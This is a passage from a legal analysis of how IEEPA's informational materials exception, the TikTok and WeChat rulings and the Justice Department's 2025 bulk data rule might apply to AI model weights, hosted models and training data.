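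Amirnazmi argued that the rule was too vague for a criminal conviction, since people could reasonably disagree about when a work is "fully created and in existence". He pointed to OFAC's shifting letters about editing Iranian manuscripts. Scirica replied that the publishers had met OFAC officials and resolved their doubts. Amirnazmi, by contrast, called OFAC's hotline only after customs officers had questioned him. He asked about putting public documents on a website and exporting an unidentified "good", but never explained what ChemPlan did. The government also had to prove that he broke the rules wilfully, so a genuine misunderstanding of the law would have been a defence.

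An AI company that fully described its product to OFAC and received no clear answer would have a stronger vagueness claim than Amirnazmi did. If it also claimed a free speech right, it could ask for the stricter vagueness test that the Supreme Court applies to laws that threaten speech. The decision would be less helpful to companies that are only negotiating. Amirnazmi objected that the government had convicted him partly for preliminary talks, and the court answered that the regulations forbade "any transaction or dealing".

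### What Loper Bright changed

Since *Loper Bright*, judges have had to look for the best reading of a statute instead of deferring to the agency's. But Chief Justice Roberts wrote in that decision that the Court was not reopening earlier cases decided under *Chevron*. Holdings that a particular agency action was lawful remain precedent, and a court's reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason on its own to overrule one. *Amirnazmi* therefore still binds trial judges within the Third Circuit, and later panels of that court would normally follow it. Judges elsewhere were never bound by it and now have less reason to adopt it, because the Third Circuit held only that OFAC's reading was permissible, not that it was the best one.

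In 2025 two American human rights experts, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, sued so they could keep giving evidence and analysis to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom President Trump had sanctioned under IEEPA. The ACLU's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that courts owe no deference to OFAC's reading of the informational materials exception after *Loper Bright*, and that the best reading of the exception protects this kind of advice. According to the brief, OFAC's narrow reading appears in at least twelve sets of Treasury regulations, and the government relied on the exception in seeking dismissal while OFAC continued to read it narrowly.

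The U.S. government's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that the suit was premature, without defending OFAC's reading or mentioning *Loper Bright*. Its reasons were that the president had ordered officials to apply the sanctions "consistent with applicable law", which includes the exception, and that the plaintiffs could ask OFAC for guidance or a licence. A New York judge in a similar case had already refused to let the government's "professions of good will" defeat a free speech claim. A company that challenged a halt order before anyone enforced it should expect the government to argue again that the order does not cover exempt material and that OFAC can say whether a given model is exempt.

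If a halt order came with a regulation that repeated the existing "fully created" wording, the government would argue that the Third Circuit had already approved it, and a judge in Philadelphia would probably agree. A developer might reply that the court had approved one paragraph of the Iran regulations, which Congress had since endorsed, but the statutory question would be the same. OFAC would have a weaker case if it wrote a new rule, such as one under which weights are not information or an interactive model is never fully created. No court would defer to such a reading, and it would lack the long history that supports the original rule.

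### Weights, hosted models and fine-tuning

There is a good argument that a frozen file of weights is fully created. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model receives the same file, so it is the sort of standardised product that Scirica contrasted with custom-made work. According to the technician, TranTech instead fitted each ChemPlan package to its buyer. A weights file is also like a database in that it does nothing until someone loads it into separate software.

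The purpose of the file hurts the developer's case. People want weights because they produce new answers to new inputs, as ChemPlan's planning tool did. If being "dynamic" is enough to make a program unfinished, that reasoning applies to weights at least as well as it did to ChemPlan. A judge who applied the test of custom manufacture would reject it, since it would also exclude every standard spreadsheet and chess program from the exception. The developer would still have to win the question the Third Circuit left open, whether something valued mainly for what it makes a computer do is information at all.

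A developer whose weights are already public might do better to challenge the president's power than to rely on the exception. Willkie (2025) recounts that in November 2024 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned the Treasury's sanctions on Tornado Cash because the department had exceeded its authority under IEEPA. The judges reasoned that nobody can own or control self-executing code that its makers can no longer change, so the code is not property that IEEPA lets the president block. Developers can't recall published weights either, but they often release them under licence terms, which look like a claim of ownership, and they can always stop distributing their own copies.

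The analogy with ChemPlan is closer for a hosted model. The customer's prompt serves the same function as ChemPlan's input variables, and the answer, like the customised report, does not exist until the customer asks for it. OFAC's ban on services that help to create a work also counts against the provider. The provider could cite the exemption for magazine subscriptions, but every subscriber to a magazine receives the same issue, while a model composes its answer for one person, and the 2003 database letter protected only searching and sorting.

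Some differences from Amirnazmi favour the provider. The Iranian company was to install ChemPlan on its own hardware, whereas a hosted model never leaves the provider. The provider could argue that each answer is complete when it leaves the server, so it exports only finished works. The government would reply that OFAC's rule depends on whether the work exists at the date of the transaction, when the customer has paid but the answer has not been generated. The government is right on the wording of the rule. Scirica's reason for the rule fits a hosted model less well, because he had in mind works that depend on an embargoed buyer's money, and the model exists whether or not any particular customer pays. A judge looking for the best reading might give that difference more weight than the Third Circuit had to. A provider that sold a library of answers it had already generated would avoid the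 problem.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the position that giving someone access to a model is an export, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls novel. That position may have weakened an argument the government might want to make, that a hosted model is a service and nothing crosses the border except a few messages. Commerce was acting under a different statute, so its position does not settle what "exportation" means in IEEPA. A provider would still quote it, because the exception applies to exports.

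A model fine-tuned to order is the easiest case for the government. As with custom training, the weights the buyer wants do not exist when the parties sign, so a court following *Amirnazmi* would not need a theory about dynamic programs. Scirica also cited Amirnazmi's offers to customise ChemPlan as evidence, although the Iranian company had ignored them for years. If a laboratory sells a standard model and advertises that it will adapt it, a prosecutor could similarly cite the advertisement.

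The comparison is less reliable when the standard product and the custom work can be separated. ChemPlan's database and planning tool came as one product, and the Third Circuit had no reason to ask whether Amirnazmi could have sold the database alone. Fine-tuning, by contrast, often produces a small additional file, called an adapter, that runs alongside the original weights without changing them. A developer could decline to make the adapter but still export the standard weights and claim the exception for them.

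Many developers also offer automated fine-tuning, in which the client uploads examples and the developer's servers train the model. The resulting model is made from one client's data at that client's request, which could weaken the developer's argument that this is a standard service because every client uses the same tool. The trial judge in *Amirnazmi* counted it against ChemPlan that users could enter their own data and receive customised reports.

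## The TikTok and WeChat orders

In August 2020 President Trump invoked IEEPA against TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese-owned apps that millions of Americans used to exchange videos and messages. His Commerce Secretary prohibited American companies from supplying the services that the apps needed to run, but did not prohibit the videos or messages themselves. Three trial judges blocked the bans. Two of them found that the government was probably regulating information indirectly, although they disagreed about what "indirectly" means. The third relied on the First Amendment.

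### The orders and the lists

In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over communications technology from companies controlled by foreign adversaries. On 6 August 2020 he applied it to TikTok, a video-sharing app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, and to WeChat, Tencent's app for messaging, social media and payments. He justified both orders on much the same grounds, that the Chinese Communist Party might obtain the personal data the apps collected and might use the apps for censorship and disinformation. A week later he also ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, in a separate process supervised by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States.

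Each August order left it to the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, to list the forbidden transactions within 45 days. The TikTok list, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) quoted in full, had five items:

- distributing or updating the app through an app store, from 27 September;
- hosting it on internet servers, from 12 November;
- content delivery services, which keep copies of material close to users so that it loads quickly, from the same date;
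- contracts with network operators to carry its traffic, from the same date;
- using its code or functions in other software in the United States, also from 12 November.

The WeChat list was to take effect on 20 September. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the list included similar bans on app stores, hosting and traffic, plus a ban on using the app to transfer money to or from anyone in the United States. Commerce said the prohibitions applied only to dealings between businesses. But Ross said in public that WeChat would be shut down "for all practical purposes", and his department predicted in its memorandum on TikTok that the bans would make that app much less usable.

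### Purpose or effect

Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked the app-store ban on TikTok a few hours before it was due to start. He found that users' posts were information or informational materials, since many were films, photographs, art or news, which the exception lists. The government argued that it had restricted only business dealings. Nichols answered that the exception protects trade in information "whether commercial or otherwise", which would make little sense if a restriction on business could never violate it. He concluded that the "purpose and effect" of the bans was to reduce the number of American users to zero, and that this was at least indirect regulation of those materials.

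He did not have to choose between purpose and effect, because both led to the same result. Judge Wendy Beetlestone relied on effect in *Marland v. Trump* (2020), a suit by three people who made a living from TikTok videos. On 30 October, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, she blocked all five bans. The government argued that the exception applies only where information is the "intended object" of a restriction, and that its object was TikTok's commercial transactions. Beetlestone answered that Congress had rejected this reading in 1988, when it added the word "indirectly" to stop judges from excusing the effect of embargoes on books and magazines as incidental to a commercial purpose. She found it enough that the bans would prevent 100 million Americans from exchanging material with some 600 million users abroad.

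Nichols agreed with the government on that point in December, in a second opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), but still ruled against it. He argued, partly from grammar, that "directly or indirectly" describes how a regulator reaches the thing being regulated. A rule therefore regulates information indirectly only if the government is trying to control information by restricting something else. If the government is trying to control something other than information, the loss of information is an incidental burden, which the exception allows.

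Nichols determined the government's aim from the president's order and the Commerce memorandum, and gave little weight to what the government's lawyers later told him. The documents named two goals, keeping Americans' data from China and keeping Chinese propaganda out of the United States. The memorandum also defined the data to include "text, images, video, and audio", because China could use them to train facial and voice recognition. Commerce's description of its target closely matched the statute's examples of informational materials.

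Nichols illustrated the test with the *New York Times*. Closing the newspaper for smuggling drugs along with its copies might not indirectly regulate news, but closing it to keep out Russian propaganda would, even if the government did so only by forbidding banks, paper suppliers and web hosts to deal with it.

Both judges had to distinguish *Walsh v. Brady*, the 1991 decision in which an appeals court let OFAC stop a poster dealer from travelling to Cuba. Beetlestone thought the travel ban was too remote from the posters to count as regulating them, whereas a ban on hosting TikTok plainly did regulate the materials shared on it. Nichols emphasised that the travel ban had served the embargo's general goals of denying Cuba hard currency and making a political statement. He also noted the *Walsh* court's own example of a forbidden indirect regulation, letting Americans import informational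 materials but making them pay into a blocked account.

*Walsh* supports the purpose test less firmly than Nichols suggested, because the court was explaining why it would defer to OFAC and did not hold that the exception depends on purpose. Nichols's own dictionary definition of "prohibit" includes "severely hinder", and a government can severely hinder a trade it doesn't want to stop. Beetlestone's reading fits the history better, but almost any embargo hinders some exchange of information, and she gave no test for when the effect becomes too "tangential" to matter, beyond saying that the case before her was not close. Nichols admitted that his test would produce hard cases too. It also rewards careful drafting, because officials can learn from a lost case what to leave out of the next memorandum.

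### Personal communications

IEEPA has protected personal messages since 1977, so long as they do not involve "a transfer of anything of value". The government correctly argued that some TikTok posts had economic value. One of the plaintiffs in Philadelphia earned between $5,000 and $10,000 for each video she made for a brand, and another received $12,000 for promoting chewing gum. The government also argued more broadly that every post had value to TikTok, which profits from its users' presence.

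Nichols rejected the broader argument because it would leave the exception covering almost nothing. Telephone companies and the post office also earn money from the messages they carry, yet Congress protected letters and telephone calls by name. In December he held that the thing of value must pass between the participants in the communication. A birthday card containing a banknote is therefore outside the exception, but paying for a stamp does not take a letter outside it. Since most private messages and comments on TikTok involved no such transfer, he found that the bans probably violated this exception as well. Beetlestone did not decide the question.

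The personal communications exception has some advantages over the one for informational materials. It is not confined to imports and exports, so it can cover two Americans writing to each other. Neither the statute's "otherwise controlled" limit nor OFAC's rule about unfinished works applies to it. The WeChat plaintiffs based their IEEPA claim on this exception. But Nichols's reading of it helps a service that carries messages between people much more than one that is a party to the conversation.

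### The government's other arguments

The government's most serious objection was that Congress could not have meant to create an "IEEPA-free zone" in which a hostile state could dominate American data services. Nichols conceded that there was "something to this argument", particularly as adversaries make more use of data, but he noted that the statute also protects news wires, which a hostile state could exploit in the same way. Beetlestone answered that Congress had created exactly such a zone. Her reading of the text is sound, and the problem the government raised was a good reason for Congress to change the law.

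The government also warned that a broad reading would make asset freezes, a standard sanction, useless. Beetlestone replied that freezes have always been subject to the exceptions, and that some might affect information too remotely to violate them. This leaves OFAC uncertain about freezing the assets of a foreign company that also owns a newspaper. If the freeze silenced the newspaper, the company could at least argue under an effects test that it violated the exceptions. Under Nichols's test, the freeze would probably stand if the government had imposed it because of the company's arms deals.

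The government relied on the "fully created" rule, saying that most TikTok videos do not exist until people open the app. The courts gave three different answers. In September Nichols observed that users can film a video with their phone's camera and post it later, so it is finished before TikTok receives it. In December he criticised the rule itself, writing that it mostly repeated the statute and wrongly assumed that a ban on services such as marketing could never be an indirect attempt to control information. Beetlestone, who had to follow *Amirnazmi*, dismissed the question of when a video exists as "technical and metaphysical". She read *Amirnazmi* as distinguishing custom-made material from material meant for wide circulation, and put TikTok, with about 700 million users, on the protected side.

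The exception does not cover acts that the Espionage Act forbids, and the government suggested that this limit applied. Nichols found it implausible that users' films, photographs or personal details were defence secrets. The government also cited a later provision that lets presidents use IEEPA against people who steal American technology through cyber-espionage, but both judges held that the exceptions still limit that power.

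Finally, the government said that only Congress could supervise emergency measures. Both judges disagreed, because the plaintiffs were challenging the Commerce Department's lists and not the declaration of an emergency. Judges may review an agency's actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but not the president's. Nichols also faulted Commerce under that statute because it had never considered making the bans depend on whether ByteDance sold TikTok. The government admitted that the bans would have taken effect even after a sale. An agency that ignores such an obvious alternative acts unlawfully, whether or not the thing it bans is information.

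Beetlestone's injunction applied nationwide, although only three users had sued. The Supreme Court restricted nationwide injunctions in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), but it still allows judges to give plaintiffs complete relief. Beetlestone had reasoned that the three creators needed their millions of followers to keep the app, and that no hosting company could keep it running for them alone. That reasoning might well still support a nationwide injunction after *CASA*.

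### Why the WeChat case turned on free speech

American users of WeChat sued over the order, and they had strong evidence that they could not replace the app. It had 19 million regular users in the United States. Many spoke little English, and China blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, so they had no other practical way to reach relatives there. Elaine Peng ran a mental health charity for Chinese communities, with 110 volunteers and more than 400 clients, most of whom were elderly, spoke little English, or both. She had spent weeks trying to move them to other apps and largely failed. The charity also kept its client records and counselling conversations on WeChat.

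Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat bans on 19 September. She found "serious questions" about whether closing the users' main channel of communication amounted to censorship or a prior restraint. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, a judge can grant a temporary injunction on that basis if denying it would hurt the plaintiffs far more than granting it would hurt the government, and the plaintiffs meet the other requirements. She therefore did not have to find that the users would probably win, or to rely on IEEPA's exceptions.

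Beeler thought the users had a serious case even if the bans were content-neutral and only intermediate scrutiny applied. For rules on the time, place or manner of speech, that test also requires the government to leave people other adequate ways to communicate. According to WGBH's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Administration's U.S. WeChat Ban* (2020), she accepted that national security was a significant interest but found the government's evidence scant. She also saw obvious alternatives to a complete ban, such as keeping the app off government devices. JURIST's *Federal judge blocks Trump ban on WeChat downloads* (2020) noted that Apple and Google did not have to remove WeChat from their stores that Sunday.

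A week after the WeChat ruling, Beetlestone refused the TikTok creators an emergency order on the same kind of claim because they had not shown that their constitutional arguments would probably succeed. They won a month later on their statutory argument, which suggests why IEEPA's exceptions are so useful to plaintiffs. The creators did not have to prove that TikTok was irreplaceable to them as speakers, and Beetlestone did not have to weigh the danger from China against their interest in speaking because, she said, Congress had already done so.

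The government appealed, but President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021 and the appeals ended. No appeals court decided whether a regulation's purpose or its effect determines if it is indirect. The rulings by Nichols and Beetlestone are preliminary decisions by trial judges, so other judges may follow them but don't have to.

### Attempts to change the law

Congress first tried to narrow the exception. In February 2023 Representative Michael McCaul introduced the Deterring America's Technological Adversaries Act, or DATA Act, which would have removed sensitive personal data from the protection of IEEPA's exceptions and required sanctions on companies that passed such data to entities under Chinese influence. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 24 to 16, with Republicans in favour and Democrats against, but it went no further.

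The RESTRICT Act, which Senators Mark Warner and John Thune introduced in March, would have left IEEPA unchanged and given the Commerce Secretary a separate power to stop transactions in communications technology from six named adversaries, including China and Russia. The bill did not repeat the informational materials exception, so a company could not have relied on it. The Secretary was to give priority to certain technologies, including artificial intelligence. Civil liberties groups objected that the power was too broad, and the bill never received a vote.

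Congress eventually passed a much narrower law. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Biden signed in April 2024, forbids app stores and hosting companies to support TikTok unless ByteDance sells it. Commerce had tried to ban both services, among others, in 2020. The law gave ByteDance 270 days, until 19 January 2025, and let the president allow up to 90 more if a sale was in progress. A company that continued to distribute the app could be fined up to $5,000 per user. Because Congress imposed the ban itself, TikTok could not argue that it exceeded the president's powers under IEEPA and could challenge it only on constitutional grounds.

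### TikTok v. Garland

The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent on 17 January 2025, a week after hearing the case. In an unsigned opinion, the justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They noted that the law regulated who could own TikTok and that ByteDance was foreign, but accepted that closing the platform would burden its American users' speech.

The Court then applied intermediate scrutiny. TikTok argued for strict scrutiny because Congress had singled out one speaker. The Court replied that Congress could do so for a reason unrelated to speech, and that it had one here because TikTok collected large amounts of data about 170 million Americans and Chinese law could oblige ByteDance to hand the data over. The justices considered this interest well founded and deferred to the judgment of Congress and the president about the risk. They found the law no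 broader than necessary, because it prohibited only Chinese control and let TikTok continue under another owner. TikTok proposed alternatives, including rules on disclosure and data sharing, but the government did not have to choose the least restrictive one.

The government's second reason was that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw. Because that reason concerns content, it would have made intermediate scrutiny much harder to justify. The Court avoided that problem by finding that Congress would have passed the law for the sake of the data alone. The same two reasons had hurt the government in 2020, when Nichols treated the propaganda aim as proof that it was targeting information and did not accept the data aim as a justification. He also counted the data as information. A motive that defeats an IEEPA order can therefore leave a statute unharmed in a First Amendment case.

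Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that the First Amendment plainly applied. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would survive stricter scrutiny. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow and depended on TikTok's size, its data collection and its exposure to a foreign adversary. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while he arranged a sale, a remedy Evans describes as largely unprecedented in American policy.

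### Hosting and payments for an AI service

If a president used IEEPA to forbid cloud companies from hosting an AI service and banks from processing its customers' payments, describing the orders as rules for businesses would do little to protect them after the 2020 rulings. If the service's answers are information and cross a border, Beetlestone's reasoning would weigh heavily against the hosting ban, whatever its purpose, because the service cannot answer anyone without servers.

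Under Nichols's test, officials' written reasons would matter most. An order based on the fear that customers would learn to make a pathogen would target information, while one based on the fear that the model would break into computer networks would target conduct. In the second case, the loss of the model's answers would be a side effect, like the news that readers miss when the police close a newspaper for smuggling. An order that gave both reasons would be vulnerable, because Nichols held that a lawful aim does not rescue a measure that also targets information.

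The WeChat list included a ban on payments, but Beeler's reasoning was about closing a channel of communication and would not necessarily protect an app's money transfers by themselves. The blocked Cuban account in *Walsh* is a better precedent for an AI provider, because a rule that let foreigners receive a model's answers but stopped them from paying would work in much the same way. Freezing one sanctioned customer's accounts would be easier to defend under Nichols's test if the government acted because of who the customer was, and not because of the answers he received from the model.

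The provider of a hosted model would lack several advantages that TikTok had. The government argued that most TikTok videos were unfinished, but by December it did not dispute that users were sharing information or informational materials. It would certainly dispute this for some AI outputs, especially working computer code. TikTok also carried material from its users to an audience, whereas a hosted model's answers resemble the custom-made work that *Amirnazmi* left unprotected. The provider could reply that Beetlestone considered the whole platform, not each video, and that a service with millions of customers contributes to the wide circulation she wanted to protect.

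The exception for personal communications would help less. WeChat only carries messages between friends, whereas an AI provider's machines write the reply, and on a paid service a subscription fee passes between the two sides of the exchange. A free service would avoid the payment problem, but its lawyers would still have to persuade a judge that an exchange with a machine is a "personal communication". The exception would more clearly protect people who use an AI service to translate or send messages to each other.

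Location also matters. TikTok's case was easy because its videos constantly crossed borders. As with domestic training, an American company that serves American customers from American machines exports nothing for the exception to protect, and the president has no power over it without a foreign interest. The closest parallel to TikTok is a Chinese company that answers American customers from servers abroad, and the 2020 rulings would help it most.

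The same Chinese company would be the most vulnerable to legislation. It collects what its customers type, as TikTok collected data on its users, and Chinese law could oblige it to hand that data over, so *TikTok v. Garland* would support a law requiring a sale. The 2024 act probably does not cover a simple chatbot, because it applies to apps on which users can see what other users have posted. An American developer could distinguish *Garland* more easily. If the government's concern is what the model can do, a change of owner would not remove it, and the Court would have to consider a complete ban that the developer could not avoid through a sale, as TikTok could.

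## The Justice Department's 2025 rule on bulk personal data

The DATA Act, which would have taken sensitive personal data out of IEEPA's exceptions, died in the House, but the executive branch soon reached much the same result by regulation. In February 2024 President Biden relied on IEEPA to direct the Attorney General to restrict hostile countries' access to Americans' data. He widened the May 2019 emergency that Trump had used against TikTok and WeChat rather than declaring a new one. The resulting rule, 28 C.F.R. Part 202, took effect in April 2025. In it, the Justice Department argues that personal data such as location records and genomes fall outside the informational materials exception. The wording would easily cover model weights, which makes this the executive branch's most developed argument for excluding them too.

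### What the rule restricts

The rule limits dealings with China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, with companies based there or at least half owned by such companies, and with people who live there or work for those countries or companies. *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) explains that the rule covers six kinds of data, including genomic, health, financial, biometric and location data. Most of these are covered only above a threshold number of Americans over twelve months, which is as low as 100 for genomic data. The rule applies even if people's names are removed. Data about government employees or sensitive sites has no threshold.

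Americans may not sell such data to these buyers. They may hire them as employees or vendors, or accept their investment, even where this gives the buyers access to most kinds of covered data. Americans who do this must follow federal security requirements, commission a yearly audit and keep records for ten years. An American who sells the data to a buyer in another country must make that buyer promise not to resell it to the six countries. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

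*Data Security*, an official overview from the Department of Justice, describes the programme as "what are effectively export controls". That description creates a legal difficulty, because IEEPA gives the president no power to regulate exports of information. In the TikTok litigation, the government could at least claim that it was restricting business services and that any loss of information was a side effect. Here the data itself is what the buyer wants and the government withholds, so the Department had to argue that the data is not "information" in the statute's sense.

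### Expressive material only

The rule's exemption for informational materials repeats the statute almost word for word. Only the definition of the term, in the eCFR, narrows it. The definition is "limited to expressive material" and excludes "data that is technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive". It then gives Congress's list of examples, from publications to news wire feeds, but introduces it with "includes" where the statute has "including but not limited to". Works not on the list can still qualify, but only if they are expressive.

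The Department gave two examples. In one, an American agrees to build a dataset of personal data to a foreign buyer's specifications, such as particular fields and date ranges, and to sell it. The dataset does not exist when they sign, so the exception does not apply. This is an ordinary use of the "fully created" rule, and *Amirnazmi* supports it. In the other, a company already holds several databases and offers, for a fee, to match the records about the same people and sell the combined set. The Department treats the matching as a "substantive alteration or enhancement" of the databases. OFAC once objected to correcting Iranian manuscripts on the same ground.

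Neither example depends on whether the data is expressive. But suppose the company had matched the records at its own expense and then offered the finished dataset to anyone who would pay. The dataset would exist before any buyer signed, and nobody would alter it for the buyer, so it would be the sort of mass-produced material that Judge Scirica thought OFAC could not regulate. Only the new requirement of expression would keep that sale outside the exception. Data brokers often sell standard products, so the government would have to defend that requirement for much of the trade the rule was meant to stop.

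### Congress's list and the word "information"

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the final rule with its explanatory preamble, argues mainly from the statute's examples. Artworks, literature and news are expressive, and the Department reads the other examples as media "that may be carrying such expressive content".

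The ACLU (2024) objected in its comments on the draft that microfiche, tapes, compact disks and CD ROMs can store almost any kind of information. It also pointed out that Congress protected "information" as well as "informational materials", and that the Department's reading makes the first word redundant. On the text alone, the ACLU has the stronger argument. Congress wrote "any information", dictionaries define information to include facts and data, and a list of people's addresses is plainly information. The phrase "including but not limited to" doesn't settle the matter by itself, because an open list can still be limited to one kind of thing.

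The legislative history is more evenly balanced. The Department of Justice contends that when Congress amended the exception in 1994, it knowingly accepted a meaning narrower than the dictionary's. The Department's best evidence is that Congress left the "fully created" rule in place. But that rule concerns when a work exists, and accepting it does not imply accepting a limit on the kind of content covered, especially since the negotiators had complained of narrow readings. The government's position has also changed since *Cernuda*, when it would have excluded paintings because they conveyed no information. The Department now excludes personal data because it conveys information without expression.

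The failed DATA Act also suggests that the exceptions cover personal data, since its supporters would have had little reason to remove such data if they thought it was already excluded. But judges give unenacted bills little weight.

### Ideas and the facts behind them

The Department's strongest argument is that Congress wanted to protect the exchange of ideas under embargoes, and a Chinese company that buys location data from a million phones is not exchanging ideas. The Department thought it unreasonable to read a statute written for foreign threats as forbidding the government to regulate cross-border sales of data that it already regulates at home. A similar argument failed in the TikTok cases, but there Commerce had defined the data to include users' videos and photographs, which are expressive under any definition.

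The ACLU answered that ideas cannot be separated from the facts on which they rest. It cited journalists who had used a data broker's records to trace visitors to Jeffrey Epstein's island, and academics who had used location data to study how visits by financial regulators affected share prices. It asked whether such data would become "expressive" if the journalists published it with their article, or if they released it on its own for others to report on. The Department's preamble cites a similar case, in which the magazine *WIRED* obtained location data from an American broker and found 38,474 signals from up to 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly holds American nuclear weapons. The Department used the investigation to show how dangerous the data was, but *WIRED* had also used the data to report a news story.

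After comments on the draft, the Department of Justice excluded metadata that ordinarily accompanies expressive works, such as the location stored in a digital photograph. The rule also excludes data that is lawfully public or in open repositories, and unpaid research exchanges. These exclusions keep most journalism and science outside the rule's restrictions, but a newspaper that wanted to sell its underlying data to a Chinese partner would still have to work out what the rule means by "expressive."

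One commenter argued that bulk personal data is constitutionally protected speech and that the informational materials exception must therefore cover it. The Department replied that Congress meant to advance "core First Amendment principles", not to import all of First Amendment doctrine. As evidence, it noted that even a novel falls outside the exception until someone has written it. It added that courts have regularly upheld limits on selling credit reports, telephone customers' records and similar data.

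The ACLU relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of pharmacy records for marketing and wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". The ACLU conceded that the government could probably regulate data brokers without violating the First Amendment, but argued that the exception, unlike the First Amendment, gives the government no chance to justify a restriction. If so, the privacy cases the Department cited do not help the Department, because they show only that a restriction can be justified. The ACLU added that Congress could legislate instead, and had done so in April 2024 with a statute on data exports to foreign adversaries. The Department considered that statute too narrow to address the threat.

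### Deference and the first lawsuits

*Loper Bright* still allows judges to respect a power to define terms that Congress has expressly delegated. The Department of Justice claims such a power because IEEPA lets the president issue "regulations prescribing definitions" needed to exercise the authorities it grants. The ACLU called this a general power to make rules, not the authority over a particular term that the Supreme Court had in mind. A model developer could add that the exception lists authorities IEEPA does *not* grant, so a power to define terms for exercising the granted authorities is a strange basis for narrowing the exception. Officials do have to decide where their authority ends, but judges need not accept their answer.

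The definition also lacks the long history that helps OFAC's "fully created" rule, since the Department adopted it some thirty years after Congress last amended the exception. The Department's fallback position is that its definition is the best reading of the exception, and it would probably have to win that argument in court.

No court appears to have ruled on it yet. The first significant decision under the rule came on 16 June 2026 in *Baker v. Index Exchange*. John Baker alleged that an online advertising company had sent data about his use of a Bible website to Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, according to Bloomberg Law's *Index Exchange Must Face Wiretap Claim Over China Data Transfer*. The federal wiretap statute allows an interception if one party consents, as the website had, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). Judge Matthew Kennelly held that an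 alleged violation of the data rule could count as the tort and let the case proceed. He did not decide whether Index Exchange had broken the rule, and he left for later whether the data met its thresholds, as Ropes & Gray's *Federal District Court Allows Bulk Data Rule-Based Class Claim to Proceed* (2026) explains.

Defendants in related suits have argued that the rule exceeds the Department's authority under IEEPA. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of the DOJ Bulk Sensitive Data Regulations* lists that question as unresolved after *Baker*. In August Anderson and colleagues reported that one such defendant, Xandr, was still waiting for a ruling on its motion to dismiss, and that a court had consolidated the suits against Google. The first judge to interpret the definition may therefore do so in a private dispute about advertising identifiers, without the government as a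 party. Those identifiers express almost nothing, so the facts would favour upholding the definition. A government that wanted to apply the definition to weights could then cite that ruling.

A company that wants an earlier answer can ask the Department for an advisory opinion. Under the procedure proposed in the Federal Register (2024), the company must describe an actual transaction and identify everyone involved, and the opinion does not bind other agencies. A laboratory could not use the procedure just to ask whether its next model would be exempt.

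### Training datasets

The rule already covers some training data. The Department of Justice lists AI development among the ways adversaries could use Americans' personal data, and a hospital company that sold a large set of patient records to a Chinese laboratory for training would violate the rule. Text copied from public websites is mostly outside the rule because the underlying data is public. A president would need a new order to stop trade in training data generally, and its drafters could borrow the 2025 rule's definition.

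That definition would split training data awkwardly. Novels, newspaper articles and photographs are things Congress named, and they should stay protected when someone combines them into one file. Machine logs, protein measurements and sensor readings would lose protection, although on the ACLU's reading they are facts and so information. Developers also pay people to write example answers, which are plainly expressive, and to choose the better of two answers, which is harder to classify because it records an opinion as a single number. Computer code is harder still, and courts have struggled with its mixture of speech and conduct in First Amendment cases about DVD decryption and gun-printing files.

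The terms of sale may matter more than the content. Developers often order training data to specification, and the Department's first example closely fits those contracts. If a laboratory in China commissions 50,000 worked mathematics solutions from an American supplier, the supplier cannot rely on the exception, because the solutions do not exist yet. A supplier that sells the same finished collection to every customer could rely on it. The second example would affect companies that process a client's existing data. Removing duplicates resembles the copy editing that OFAC came to accept in 2004, but labelling each item, or combining collections so that a model can learn from the connections between them, looks more like enhancement.

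### Model weights under the definition

The definition fits weights better than it fits the personal data the Department wrote it for. A record of where someone sleeps informs anyone who reads it, but a file of weights does not. "Technical, functional, or otherwise non-expressive" is a fair description of such a file. A judge could hold that weights are not information without accepting that only expressive works qualify. That holding would still protect factual data but would exclude a file that is useful only when a machine runs it. The government could more easily defend that narrower position than the Department's full definition.

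The developer's best reply is to compare model weights to a compact disk. Nobody can read either one by eye, and Congress protected compact disks because of what a machine plays from them. The Department's phrase about media "carrying" expressive content seems to allow the comparison. The comparison is imperfect because a disk plays back the recording that someone put on it, while a model composes new text. Models can repeat passages from their training data, but few people download them for that purpose.

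A developer would probably gain little by publishing the weights together with a research paper. In explaining its treatment of metadata, the Department of Justice said it wanted to stop people using expressive works "as a conduit" for unrelated data, and a government lawyer would make the same point about a large weights file attached to a short paper. The paper would keep its protection as a publication, however technical its subject. It is less clear whether tables of measurements released with it would be protected, and the word "technical" in the definition could do the most damage to ordinary science there.

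Parts of the Department's reasoning would not carry over to weights. Its confidence about the First Amendment rested on a long line of privacy laws governing the sale of personal records, and the United States has no comparable tradition of regulating domestic sales of models. The dangers it described, such as blackmail and the tracking of soldiers, came from what the data reveals about individuals. The definition also applies only to Part 202, so an order against exporting weights would need its own regulations. A developer would argue that officials had written those regulations to win the case. The government could answer that it had already adopted the same definition in its 2025 rule on personal data.

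## Encryption source code in the 1990s

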